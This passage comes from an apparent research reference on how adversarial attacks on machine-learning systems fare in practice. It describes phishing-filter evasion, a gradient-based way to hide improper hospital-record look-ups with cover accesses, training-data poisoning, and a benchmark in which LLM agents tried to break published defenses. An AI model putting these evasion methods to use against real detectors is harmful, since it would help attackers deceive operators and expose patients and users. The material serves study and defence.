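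The phishing pages are a harder test. Registration doesn't help, because a filter has to judge pages from people who would never register. Maintenance can help a lot. When Ji and colleagues added 103 images to a list of 3,064 known logos, Phishpedia's detection rate for pages imitating known brands rose from 74% to 88%. But Phishpedia also raised false alarms on 16% of legitimate pages, which no operator could tolerate. PhishIntention, a related detector with additional checks, raised no false alarms but caught only 66% of the phishing pages. So measures other than adversarial training can also reduce one kind of mistake while increasing another.

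After an attack, it is easy to name a measure that would have stopped it. But if cryptographic keys had been in place, the tax fraudsters might have stolen them. To show that a measure works, an operator would have to introduce it and check whether total losses fall, including losses from whatever the attackers try next. Raff and colleagues don't have such data for any of the eight cases.

They make exceptions to their advice for governments, banks and companies whose models end up in other companies' products. They want everyone else to include robustness in their long-term plans, because adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest option for criminals if companies fix only the ordinary weaknesses.

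### Why so few known cases?

An empty incident database can mean that nobody carries out these attacks, or that nobody hears about them. For an attack to become public, the victim has to notice it, recognize it as an adversarial example and report it. Suppose each of these steps happens one time in ten. Then only one successful attack in 1,000 becomes public, and the chance that none of $n$ successful attacks does is

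$$(1 - 0.001)^n$$

With 100 successful attacks, the chance of an empty database is about 90%, so we could learn almost nothing from finding it empty. With 10,000, the chance is about 0.005%, and an empty database would be strong evidence that there had been fewer. The one-in-ten figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that each attack is discovered independently, whereas a victim might notice or miss an entire campaign. Still, the lack of known cases is much stronger evidence against widespread use than against occasional use by a few skilled attackers.

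The one-in-ten figure for noticing an attack may even be too high. None of the 21 practitioners in the 2023 interviews monitored their models for adversarial attacks. A company that does notice one may prefer to keep quiet about it.

Apruzzese and colleagues say that real attackers may compute gradients but that nobody can prove it yet. They want researchers to develop forensic methods for adversarial examples. For a phishing page, an investigator could compare the phisher's logo with the company's official image. Recoloring leaves an obvious difference, while PGD, a gradient-based attack, leaves a faint pattern across almost every pixel. But the investigator would need the image that the phisher started from, and Ji and colleagues had to guess which one that was.

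Forensic methods that look only for gradients could also miss many attacks. Nasr and colleagues accept that an attacker might not use gradients, and describe one who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best. This is still a systematic search for an adversarial example, so the absence of gradients doesn't imply that attackers are merely guessing.

The random checks that Raff and colleagues recommend would provide better evidence than incident reports. If an operator checks $n$ randomly chosen answers and finds no successful attack, it can be 95% confident that such attacks make up less than about $3/n$ of all answers. For example, if staff checked 3,000 random pages that a phishing filter had allowed and found no phishing, the limit would be 0.1%. They would only have to recognize a phishing page, not understand how it fooled the filter. A 0.1% limit could still mean almost 100 missed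 pages in every 100,000 allowed, so a large service would have to check many more.

### Can AI agents do the work?

The need for expertise may be one reason criminals avoid sophisticated attacks, and AI agents (models that can write and run code to complete a task) might reduce that need. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break defenses against adversarial examples without human help. It used 51 working implementations of published defenses and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent received a defense's code and 1,000 images. It succeeded if it reduced the defense's accuracy to less than half the normal level while keeping pixel changes within the usual limit.

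The agent worked in four steps. The best model on the published defenses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far:

| Step | Defenses out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense correctly | 31 |
| Make it possible to compute a gradient | 22 |
| Carry out a useful one-step attack | 13 |
| Break the defense with a repeated attack like PGD | 11 |

Many of the failures came from old or messy software rather than the mathematics. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Some of the later failures were due to obfuscated gradients, which Athalye and colleagues had shown researchers how to overcome in 2018.

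The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified exercises, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke only six of the 51 published implementations (one caption says nine), fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A test on the exercises alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for realistic code.

The attempts cost $0.51 per defense with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with OpenAI's o1, which broke three of the 51. That is roughly $4 for each published defense broken with Claude and $64 with o1. These figures exclude the work of building the agent, which mattered because general-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses.

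The 21% success rate doesn't show what agents can do today, because the models date from 2024 and early 2025 and much stronger ones have since replaced them. During training, the models might also have seen published attacks on some of the defenses. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, because the success rate hardly changed when they gave the model the attack paper.

An agent in this test has the defense's code, full access to the model and unlimited attempts, none of which a phisher facing a commercial filter has. Cheap agents are therefore a more immediate concern for products that customers can take apart, such as Cylance's, and for models that companies also publish, such as Google's file identifier. Cheaper attacks would probably raise $p$ in Raff and colleagues' cost model, so a company that rightly decided against a robust model in 2023 might have to repeat the calculation.

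Agents could make a bigger difference by supplying the kind of expertise that won the phishing contest. Building a tool that produces varied attacks, which Konstantin Berlin of Sophos called the expensive part, is a programming job, but *AutoAdvExBench* doesn't measure how well agents do it. Apruzzese and colleagues have published the 2021 contest's submissions and query records, which could serve as a baseline. If CUJO AI made the contest's seven models available, a good test would be to give agents those models and the same ten pages, then compare the money and human hours they need with what the winning teams spent.

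## How can a reader rate a particular study?

Ivarsson and Gorschek wrote their four relevance criteria for techniques that people use, so the criteria need new wording to fit an attack or a defense. The wording below and all the scores that follow are this reference's own.

It helps to pick one claim before scoring, because a paper can deserve different scores for different claims. For example, the study of Gmail's malware checks includes measurements on a public model and a test on Gmail itself, and the test on Gmail is much closer to practice.

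| Criterion | Question | The study gets 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Is the target a product or a faithful copy of one? | The researchers test a product in use, or a copy with the same model and the same steps before and after it |
| Scale | Are the data, the traffic and the system like those in real use? | The inputs resemble the product's own in kind and mix, and there are enough of them to support the claim |
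| Subjects | Did the practitioners, users or attackers whose behavior affects the claim take part? | Real members of at least one of these groups took part, or the study uses records of what they did |
| Research method | Does the study observe real use? | The evidence comes from a system in operation: its records, an incident or a test on the live service |

Researchers who play the attacker don't count as subjects, and neither do simulated attackers.

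If a study's claim is only about what a model or service does with an input, the reader can write "not applicable" for subjects and give a total out of three. If the claim depends on what people do, a study without human subjects gets 0 for that mark. For example, a paper claiming that a phishing page deceives customers gets 0 if no customer saw the page, but one claiming only that a classifier accepts the page can be marked "not applicable". Totals are best not converted to percentages, since a study with two marks could then rise from 50% to 67% only because its claim doesn't involve people.

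In software engineering, Barros-Justo and colleagues have reviewers note, next to each entry, the page and words in the paper that justify it, which makes the scores easier to dispute.

### Six checks outside the score

None of the four marks covers what the attacker needs. The reader should check that separately and report the answers next to the total.

| Check | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Attacker access | What must the attacker know or control, and who could realistically have that? |
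| Query budget | How many attempts does the attack need, does the operator allow them, and how does the attacker learn the result? |
| Full cost | What does the attack cost in money, computing and skilled labor, including failed attempts? |
| Feasible changes | Can the attacker make the change to a real object, and does the object still do its job? |
| Attacker's gain | What does success bring, and is there an easier way to get it? |
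| Defender's response | What can the operator do after noticing something, and how soon? |

Adding these answers up would be a mistake, because one failure can be decisive. If an attack needs parameters that no outsider can get, it doesn't matter how cheap the rest of the attack is. "Not reported" is also a useful answer, and will be the most common one for cost.

Readers can easily overlook the question about learning the result. Eykholt and colleagues point out that attackers may have to rely on indirect signs of whether an attack worked. For example, if malware stops contacting the person who sent it, a detector has probably caught it. An attack that needs 500 answers is much slower if each answer takes a day to arrive.

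When a study proposes a defense, the reader should ask the same questions about the attackers used to test it, and also ask how much accuracy the operator would lose and how much delay and staff time the defense would add.

### The hospital-records attack

The attack on hospital access logs that Eykholt and colleagues criticized is a good case for trying out the checks. *How to Cover up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used a year of logs from a major hospital, covering about 27 million look-ups by 11,591 staff. The hospital lets staff open any patient's record because a delay could be dangerous in an emergency, so improper look-ups have to be found afterward.

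The researchers' detector treats each week's log as a network of links between staff and patients' visits. It scores how normal each link looks and flags any that score below a threshold. A snoop can make a forbidden look-up seem more normal by opening other records as cover. In one example, a nurse who works with infants wants to see an elderly man's record. The nurse first opens the records of new mothers, then of women with other conditions, and then of older patients. After 20 cover look-ups, the detector accepts the forbidden one.

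The attack chooses each cover look-up with a gradient:

$$v_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{v} \; \frac{\partial s(u^*, v^*)}{\partial A_{u^* v}} \quad \text{such that} \quad s(u^*, v) > \theta$$

$u^*$ is the snoop, $v^*$ is the visit they want to read about, and $A_{u^* v}$ is 1 if the snoop has opened the record of visit $v$ that week and 0 otherwise. The derivative estimates how much more normal the forbidden look-up would seem if the snoop also opened the record of visit $v$. The attacker adds the most helpful record that the detector wouldn't flag, recalculates the derivative and repeats.

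Xu and colleagues count the whole attack as a success only if the detector flags neither the forbidden look-up nor any of the cover. They also tested attackers who knew only part of the log. The table shows how often the whole attack succeeded when the known part was a random sample:

| Cover look-ups | Whole log known | 30% known | 10% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 40% | 34% | 27% |
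| 5 | 51% | 36% | 23% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 21% |
| 50 | 77% | 23% | 10% |

The first row is not zero because the detector misses a quarter of improper look-ups anyway.

Eykholt and colleagues report that partial knowledge lowers the success rate from 77% to 70% for the forbidden look-up and from 100% to 25% for the cover. The 70% is right, but the original paper gives about 95% for the cover look-ups. The 25% probably comes from the success rate of the whole attack, which was 23% to 24%. The first section of this reference also quotes 25% for the cover and needs the same correction.

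Even with the corrected figures, a snoop with 30% of the log does slightly worse with 50 cover look-ups than with none. Each cover look-up is another chance to be caught. If each one independently had a 95% chance of passing, all 50 would pass only about 8% of the time. The snoop actually succeeds more often than that, so the failures must cluster in some of the attempts. A snoop with this much of the log should stop at about five cover look-ups, which raise the chance of success from 25% to 36%.

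### Is one patient the same as one look-up?

Eykholt and colleagues count each patient seen as one look-up when they compare a physician's 140 patients a week with the 24,749 look-ups that make up 30% of the log.

In the hospital's data, a look-up is one staff member opening the record of one visit, and reopening it in the same week doesn't count again. An average week has 82,498 look-ups of 2,916 visits, so about 28 staff members open each record. A physician who knew everyone involved with 140 patients would therefore know of roughly 3,960 look-ups, 28 times the critics' figure.

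That is still only 4.8% of the week's log. To know 30%, the physician would need the same information about roughly 875 patients. The estimate of 140 patients is generous, because hospital physicians see many of the same patients on several days, and the average staff member in the data opened only about 16 records a week. Few physicians could name every pharmacist and dietitian who opened a patient's record.

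The critics' comparison is wrong, but their conclusion holds. The lowest level of knowledge that Xu and colleagues tested was 10% to 13% of the log, depending on how they simulated that knowledge. At those levels, the best attacks succeeded 27% to 28% of the time, hardly more than the 25% for a snoop who does nothing to hide.

### What the other checks add

Xu and colleagues also give the snoop an advantage by assuming that it always knows the detector's parameters. Without that knowledge, cover look-ups can make the attack less successful. When the researchers computed ten cover look-ups for their own detector and tried them on three simpler detectors, the whole attack succeeded 8% to 15% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% without any cover.

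The snoop has a second, stranger advantage that Eykholt and colleagues don't mention. Even when the snoop knows only part of the log, in the study they still have the details of every visit, including the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures and medications. A curious nurse with that information would already know much of what they wanted to look up.

A limit on queries wouldn't hinder the attacker, who does all the calculations on a copy of the detector. Without a copy, the attacker would have no obvious way to practice, since staff presumably don't see the detector's verdicts. The paper gives no estimate of the money or labor the attack requires.

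The changes are easy to make because staff can open any record. But 50 extra look-ups would quadruple the number of records an average staff member opens in a week, which a simple count might reveal. Each extra look-up also means opening another record without a medical reason.

Snoops often have easier ways to reach their goal. According to The Hospitalist (2023), a hospital in Washington state agreed to pay $240,000 after 23 security guards allegedly used their own logins to read the records of 419 patients. A rule that flags any guard who opens a medical record would probably help more there than a more robust network. Famous patients' records also tempt snoops, and the detector is weak in that case. When Xu and colleagues simulated staff opening the most frequently viewed record without any attempt at disguise, the detector caught only 47% of them.

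The hospital's response depends on how many alarms its staff can investigate. The detector wrongly flagged about 10% of legitimate look-ups, or around 8,300 a week. If each took five minutes to check, the hospital would need about 17 full-time reviewers. More realistically, it might check only the 1,000 most suspicious look-ups. In a test where 1% of look-ups were improper, the top 1,000 included about 400 improper ones, so the hospital would have missed roughly half of all improper look-ups even without an attack. The study's starting miss rate of 25% is therefore too low.

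The study gets 1 out of 4 for relevance. It earns the mark for scale, because a year of a large hospital's logs is realistic data. It gets 0 for context because the researchers built the detector themselves. *Flagging and Ranking Suspicious Accesses in Electronic Health Record Systems* describes auditing by fixed rules as the prevalent method in healthcare. The study gets 0 for subjects because the snoops were simulated and no auditor took part, and 0 for method because it was a laboratory experiment. Xu and colleagues write that advanced detectors are only beginning to come into use and that their attack is no immediate concern for the systems hospitals have now.

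### Four studies side by side

The same criteria give very different totals for the hospital study and three others that came up earlier.

| | Hospital records | Query monitoring on CIFAR-10 | Gmail's malware checks | Commercial phishing filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A snoop can hide a look-up | Monitoring catches attacks in progress | Fooling the file identifier gets malware through Gmail | Phishers use simple tricks that give the filter trouble |
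| Context | 0: detector built for the study | 0: network trained for the study | 1: live Gmail | 1: product in use |
| Scale | 1: a year of hospital logs | 0: 100 trials per setting, no customer traffic | 0: one file | 1: a month of uncertain pages |
| Subjects | 0: simulated snoops, no auditors | 0: simulated attacker, no customers | Not applicable | 1: pages by real phishers |
| Research method | 0: laboratory experiment | 0: laboratory experiment | 1: test on the live service | 1: records from operation |
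| Total | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Totals another rater could defend | 1 to 3 of 4 | 0 to 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 to 3 of 3 | 2 to 4 of 4 |

A more generous rater could give the hospital study the mark for context, because its logs are real, and for subjects, because the logs record what thousands of real staff did. The monitoring experiment's mark for scale is debatable. Eykholt and colleagues checked for false alarms on more than 130,000 images and voice commands, which is a respectable number, although none came from customers.

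The Gmail study is the hardest to score. One file is enough to show that something is possible, so a rater could give it the mark for scale. A strict rater could object that the researchers sent the file to themselves, which is not real use, and that a victim would still have to open it. That would change the method score to 0 and the subjects score from "not applicable" to 0.

Rating the study by its best-known figure, that changing 13 bytes fools the file identifier 90% of the time, raises different problems. Nasr and colleagues used 1,130 test files, ten for each of 113 file types, and say they used the same set in every experiment. The 90% figure covers seven common types, so it apparently rests on about 70 files. The test files came from the identifier's ordinary test data, not from a collection of malware.

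The phishing case could lose the mark for scale because researchers examined only 100 pages closely. It could also lose the mark for subjects because the researchers had to guess what the phishers intended.

Because the scores leave so much room for disagreement, most of the ranking is uncertain. The phishing case scores higher than the monitoring experiment under every reading, but no other two studies are as clearly separated. A difference of one mark is too small to rank one study above another.

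The experiment by Eykholt and colleagues scores lower than the attack they criticize. Their main objection is to what the attacker knows, which the score doesn't measure.

The six checks separate the studies more clearly. The Gmail attack passes the check on access because the identifier's parameters were public, whereas the hospital attack fails it. The Gmail attack's changes are also feasible. Nasr and colleagues used Mitra, a public tool that finds bytes that can be safely changed in 40 file formats. Someone still has to understand each format well, so labor is probably the main cost, though the paper doesn't estimate it. In the phishing case, access and feasibility are hardly in doubt, because real phishers had already put the pages online. What the phishers gained is unknown, since analysts may have caught the pages.

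### One study, two companies

A relevance score describes the study, so it is the same for every reader. Whether the study matters to a company depends on that company's own answers to the six checks.

Suppose two companies accept files from customers. The first uses the public version of Google's file identifier to decide which malware scanner should examine each file. The Gmail study applies to it almost directly, and an attacker could download the same model. The second company runs every scanner on every file, so an attacker gains nothing by getting a file misidentified. That company can ignore the study unless running every scanner becomes too expensive.

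The hospital study's relevance also depends on the reader. It matters little to a hospital that audits by fixed rules. It matters more to a vendor that sells one learned detector to many hospitals, because an insider at any of them might obtain a copy of the software. If a hospital showed staff their own risk scores to discourage snooping, it would also give a snoop the feedback that the attack otherwise lacks.

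A company can save time by going through what the attacker needs and stopping at the first thing the attacker can't get, as long as it writes down what would have to change for the attack to become possible.

### Why a low score doesn't make a finding false

A score of 0 for context means that the evidence did not come from a product. The finding may still be true of products, and sometimes other evidence supports it. Xu and colleagues repeated their attack on a public log of computer logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which includes 518 events labeled as malicious. When the attacker knew the detector and the log, ten cover logins were enough to hide every malicious event they tried.

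Practitioners have noticed the weakness too. In Healthcare IT News' *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says*, a specialist warns that staff who know the system can click on more records to look normal, and recommends checking look-ups against appointments, lab tests and medications. This works well against the attack because a snoop who creates cover look-ups can't easily create an appointment. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a 2011 system that could explain more than 94% of look-ups by generating reasons for them. At the hospital that Xu and colleagues studied, the same rate would still leave reviewers almost 5,000 unexplained look-ups a week to check.

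Unrealistic assumptions can even make a finding stronger. Xu and colleagues also tried poisoning the detector's training data. They let the attacker add look-ups from any staff member's account and see the following week's log in advance, which no real snoop could do. Yet adding 100 look-ups raised the share of forbidden look-ups that escaped detection only from 26.3% to 26.5%. A weaker attacker using the same method is unlikely to do better, so a reader who dismissed the paper because its attacker is too powerful would miss its most reassuring result.

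That result is also limited, because a better poisoning method might exist and because 100 additions raised the escape rate from 12% to 56% on the Los Alamos data. Xu and colleagues think the results differ because most patients leave the hospital within days, so the detector processes mostly new patients each week, while a computer network keeps the same machines. A hospital could therefore rely on the result more safely than a company that monitors logins.

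## What would closing the gap require?

Published studies often don't report the information a reader needs for the six checks, and only researchers and companies can change that. Apruzzese and colleagues make four proposals, most of which grew out of a research seminar in July 2022. The seminar opened with survey results on how little practitioners worry about attacks on machine learning, and Apruzzese and colleagues recall industry participants remarking that real attackers guess. The proposals are worded as things researchers and companies "must" do, but a paper that doesn't follow them can still be a valid contribution.

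Apruzzese and colleagues don't use the relevance rubric, so the last column here applies it to their proposals.

| Proposal | Who has to act | Main cost | Relevance mark it could raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat models of whole systems | Researchers, with descriptions from companies | Time and space in the paper | None directly; context if researchers then test such a system |
| Costs that include human labor | Researchers, with loss figures from companies | Keeping records | None directly; subjects if the records cover real attackers or practitioners |
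| Collaboration | Companies and researchers | Staff time, legal work and some secrecy | All four |
| Released code, with tolerance for honest mistakes | Researchers, reviewers and conferences | Preparing the code and facing criticism | None; it mostly helps rigor |

Only collaboration can raise the relevance score by much. If researchers adopted the other three proposals but kept testing CIFAR-10 classifiers, they would produce better-documented laboratory studies. Jedrzejewski and colleagues found that even the studies set in industry were well documented but had low relevance. The other proposals are still worth adopting because they would provide information about access and cost that the score leaves out.

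### Describing the whole system

Apruzzese and colleagues want a threat model to state what the attacker knows and can do for every component, not just for one model. They would also drop the terms "white-box" and "black-box". Researchers would instead write that the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of a named component, and whether the attacker can read from it or write to it. For the attack on Gmail's malware checks, such a threat model might look like this:

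| Component | Attacker's knowledge | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Rule about file names | Limited, inferred from tests | Choose the attachment's name |
| File identifier | Perfect, while Gmail used the public parameters | Change bytes in the attachment |
| Malware scanners | Probably very limited | Change the same bytes, without seeing a scanner's verdict |
| Delivery | Limited | See whether the message reaches an account of their own |

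"White-box" applies only to the file identifier. An attacker who knew nothing about the other components could have failed just by leaving ".pdf" in the attachment's name. Someone who works on the product could fill in this table in an hour, but an outsider would have to guess at much of it, so even this proposal depends partly on what companies disclose.

A threat model of the whole system can also include attacks in which no component makes a mistake. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a study by Nassi and colleagues, who made real cars stop by showing them a flat "phantom" of a person. Apruzzese and colleagues count this response as correct because the designers had tuned the cars to give priority to human shapes. A researcher who counted only wrong labels might therefore have missed the attack.

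### Counting labor

Apruzzese and colleagues suggest working out the costs in order. The attacker's costs and benefits determine how likely an attack is. The likelihood and the damage together give the risk, and the operator compares the risk with the price of a countermeasure. The attacker's side comes down to

$$\text{profit} = N(sg - c) - F$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, $s$ the share that succeed, $g$ the gain from each success, $c$ the expense of each attempt and $F$ the labor needed to build the attack.

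Suppose a phisher sends out 10,000 altered pages at $1 each, 2% of them succeed, and each success brings in $150. A paper that counted only the cost of sending the pages would report a profit of $20,000. If the attack also took $30,000 worth of programming, the phisher would lose $10,000 and probably wouldn't bother.

The operator needs to estimate victims' losses rather than the attacker's gain, because the losses can be larger. If each of the 200 successful pages costs a customer $400, a defense that halves the number of successful pages saves $40,000. If there is only a 10% chance that anyone attempts the attack, the expected saving is $4,000. Researchers can't get these loss figures without help from companies.

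Labor is harder to measure than computing. Nasr and colleagues found that trying more replacement values at each step makes an attack on Google's file identifier more successful, but that the improvement soon levels off. An attacker with far more computing power would therefore gain little. For labor, Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating the time it took to write the attack's code, for example from the history of saved changes in Git, a tool programmers use to track their work. They call this estimate imperfect, and it would leave out time spent reading or trying ideas that nobody saved. A diary of hours would be better and would take the researcher a few minutes a day.

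### Released code and honest mistakes

If researchers publish the phishing attack's code, the next phisher might need only $5,000 worth of labor, turning the $10,000 loss into a $15,000 profit. The proposal to release code is therefore in some tension with the proposal to count costs. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers can have good reasons to withhold code. Releasing code that tests a defense on CIFAR-10 is much easier to justify than releasing a finished tool for evading a commercial filter, which researchers could share privately until the company has fixed the problem.

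Apruzzese and colleagues ask for a "just culture", in which people expect mistakes and look for their causes instead of punishing whoever made them. They are glad that the conference kept the DeepSec paper in its proceedings after others found flaws in its evaluation. Creating this culture is mostly up to reviewers and conferences, since a researcher who expects ridicule will keep the code private.

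Official warnings could have the same effect as ridicule. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) considers giving trained models entries in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. Researchers might see an entry as a mark against their work and stop sharing models. An entry would also seem pointless to them if nobody knew how to fix the weakness. Still, the paper suggests that an entry might at least start a useful conversation.

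### Bug bounties and legal risk

Under a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws and gets time to fix them before publication. According to *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), bounties grew out of antagonism between software companies and outside security researchers. Apruzzese and colleagues point to Meta's bounty program and to YouTube's program for handling researchers' requests. A bounty that covered evasion would let researchers test a live product with permission, which could earn a study the marks for context and research method.

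*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) notes that AI bounties had until then largely dealt with fairness and bias rather than security. In 2021, for example, Twitter offered one for finding biases in the algorithm that cropped its users' images. The paper also warns that, without established rules for disclosure, companies may prefer not to learn about their systems' vulnerabilities.

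A bounty also produces poor statistics because it pays only for successes. Ten successful evasions could come from 20 attempts or from 20,000, and an operator would draw different conclusions from each. The company could require a log of every attempt before paying, and pay a smaller amount for a well-documented failure.

Outside a bounty program, researchers may have no permission to test a company's system. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that terms of service often forbid security research, and that even bounty programs sometimes restrict it. AI developers have targeted researchers over their work, and some researchers have been told to redact parts of their findings. A company could easily promise in writing not to sue anyone who stays within agreed limits. This would help academics who have no legal department.

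### Diagrams, data and placements

A diagram of the system is probably the easiest thing for a company to share. The description of Facebook's four layers gives researchers a reason to include account checks in their experiments, and Nasr and colleagues (2025) explain how Gmail directs attachments to its scanners. Researchers can't build a faithful copy from a diagram alone, because it leaves out the thresholds and the data. Attackers can also learn from it, although a spammer who learns that Facebook checks accounts still has to obtain convincing ones.

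Sharing data is more valuable but harder. A company could remove personal details by releasing only the numbers that its model receives, such as the length and duration of each network flow. With enough realistic records, a study could earn the mark for scale. But the researchers would have no packets to change, so they could test attacks only in the feature space. Alternatively, the company could let researchers work with the original data on its premises and take only the results home.

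Researchers who work inside a company avoid this problem. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the best recent example, people at Google found a weakness in Gmail and Google then deployed a defense. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) describes a Microsoft exercise in which staff attacked the company's own machine-learning systems. Ordinary access controls and permissions turned out to be the most important protection, which an outsider with only a copy of the model couldn't have learned.

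Outsiders can't rerun tests that required inside access, such as those on Gmail's private model, and a company that pays for research can discourage results it doesn't like. Even an outside team may have to make concessions, as when the researchers who tested traffic signs agreed not to identify the cars. A contract signed before the tests began would remove some of this risk. It could let the company remove trade secrets and delay publication for a fixed period, but not veto the findings. A second team, paid by someone else, could then repeat the main test on the same system.

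The delay also raises the question of whom to warn. Software companies normally hear about a flaw first because they can repair it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that disclosures of machine-learning flaws should focus more on users. A hospital that knows its detector is easy to fool can add other checks, even if the vendor can't repair it. But a warning to thousands of customers will also reach some attackers.

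### From the laboratory to live use

Ivarsson and Gorschek's step-wise validation fits defenses well. After a laboratory test, an operator could run a new defense alongside the existing filter without letting it block anything. This would show how many false alarms it raises on real traffic, but not how attackers adapt, because the defense wouldn't affect them yet. The operator could then pilot the defense on a random selection of customers and compare them with the rest before switching it on for everyone.

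The pilot has to be large because successful attacks are rare. Suppose 0.1% of the pages that a filter allows are phishing pages, and a new defense would halve that share. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the operator would need about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx 47{,}000$$

allowed pages in each group, with $p_1 = 0.001$ and $p_2 = 0.0005$. A large filter sees that many pages within a month. But somebody has to check all 94,000 to find the phishing, and at one minute per page this would take one person about nine months. The operator could save labor by having people check only pages that customers report or that another detector finds suspicious, at the risk of missing the attacks that fool everyone.

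Nasr and colleagues' work covers both ends of this process, but it doesn't measure what criminals now get past Gmail.

Public authorities may provide another place for pilots. EU countries must set up "regulatory sandboxes", testing environments for new AI technologies. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) reports that the countries now have until August 2027 to do so.

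### Does the law create demand?

The EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit their vulnerabilities. Protective measures must suit the circumstances and the risks and, "where appropriate", deal with "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

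This wording leaves a lot to the company's judgment. A company whose model outsiders can't reach could reasonably decide that it needs no special defense, and a cost-based threat model would lead to the same conclusion. But a company that would rather not look into the matter could use the same wording as an excuse.

The duty also doesn't cover many products that researchers have studied. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring, remote biometric identification and safety components of products as examples of high-risk uses, but not spam filters, phishing filters or malware scanners. The duty would cover a recruitment system like the one that, according to the 2022 survey, job seekers spammed. But job applicants are allowed to submit CVs, so it isn't obvious that one who submits a manipulated CV is an "unauthorised" third party.

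Intent also affects which part of Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies, because one paragraph covers errors and faults and the next covers attacks. If a recruitment model misreads an oddly formatted CV, the relevant paragraph depends on whether the applicant meant to mislead the model, and the company may have no way to tell. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) find shortcomings in these provisions and argue that legal terms should match those of machine-learning research more closely.

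Companies also have more time than the original law gave them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028.

Many systems may remain exempt even after the new dates. Before the amendment passed, Soares (2026) wrote in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that systems already on the market by those dates won't have to comply unless their makers significantly modify them. Systems intended for public authorities would have to comply from the end of 2030. A company might therefore rush a product to market, or hesitate to redesign an exempt one to add a better defense.

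For systems that do fall under the law, the technical standards could matter more than the article, because a company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one such standard, on quality management, and the rest are still in development.

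The draft that covers adversarial examples is *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, or prEN 18282. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, published it in May 2026 for public comment until 15 July. According to the summary on StandICT.eu, a website about standards, the draft will provide "objective criteria" for decisions about technical solutions. These criteria could narrow the discretion that "where appropriate" leaves.

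However, DIN describes the draft as covering security specific to AI and not conventional cybersecurity. This is worrying because conventional measures are often the cheapest way to stop evasion, so a company that followed only this standard could strengthen a model and leave easier routes of attack open. The standard could even widen the gap if it accepted accuracy under attack on a public dataset as proof of security. Companies would then have a legal reason to pay for studies that reveal little about their products.

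Correcting such a mistake could take a while. In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up delayed AI standards by skipping the final vote if the public comment stage ends well. They will address the comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, companies may have to work with a first version that has already drawn criticism.

For now, the law gives companies a reason to start preparing, but little reason to open their systems to researchers. Requiring them to publish the results of a test on the complete product would create more demand for such testing. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires companies to declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but it doesn't explicitly require them to declare accuracy under attack.

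### Research that should keep its distance

Some researchers never meant to study products. In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, a talk he gave while working at Google, Carlini points out that one of the early lines of work on adversarial examples was entirely about generalization, meaning how well a model handles inputs it wasn't trained on. Work on security was separate. If two networks are equally accurate on ordinary photographs but only one changes its answer after a tiny alteration, they have learned different things, and CIFAR-10 is a sensible dataset for studying why.

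Research far from products can also warn engineers about a bad design before anyone deploys it. Apruzzese and colleagues reprint a 2022 Twitter exchange between Konstantin Berlin of Sophos and Battista Biggio, one of the field's founders. Berlin bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them at scale, and that the attacker would then have to rewrite the tool. Biggio replied that his group had wanted to show that some ideas, such as having a neural network read a program's raw bytes, are much less secure than others, and that it had never tried to get past a real antivirus product.

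Both can be right, and Apruzzese and colleagues agree. Berlin was thinking of attacks on thousands of customers, while many researchers imagine one careful attacker. A company choosing between two designs can use Biggio's result even if no criminal has ever tried the attack.

Another argument is that waiting for criminals to act would leave too little time. Athalye and colleagues write that a defense has to withstand attacks that nobody has developed yet, and researchers can't study those by collecting incidents. This is a good reason to keep some research ahead of practice, but it can justify almost any attack paper, because nobody can rule out a future attacker. Predictions in this field also have a poor record. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a 2020 forecast by the consulting firm Gartner that 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022.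 Their own search that year found no incident involving adversarial examples.

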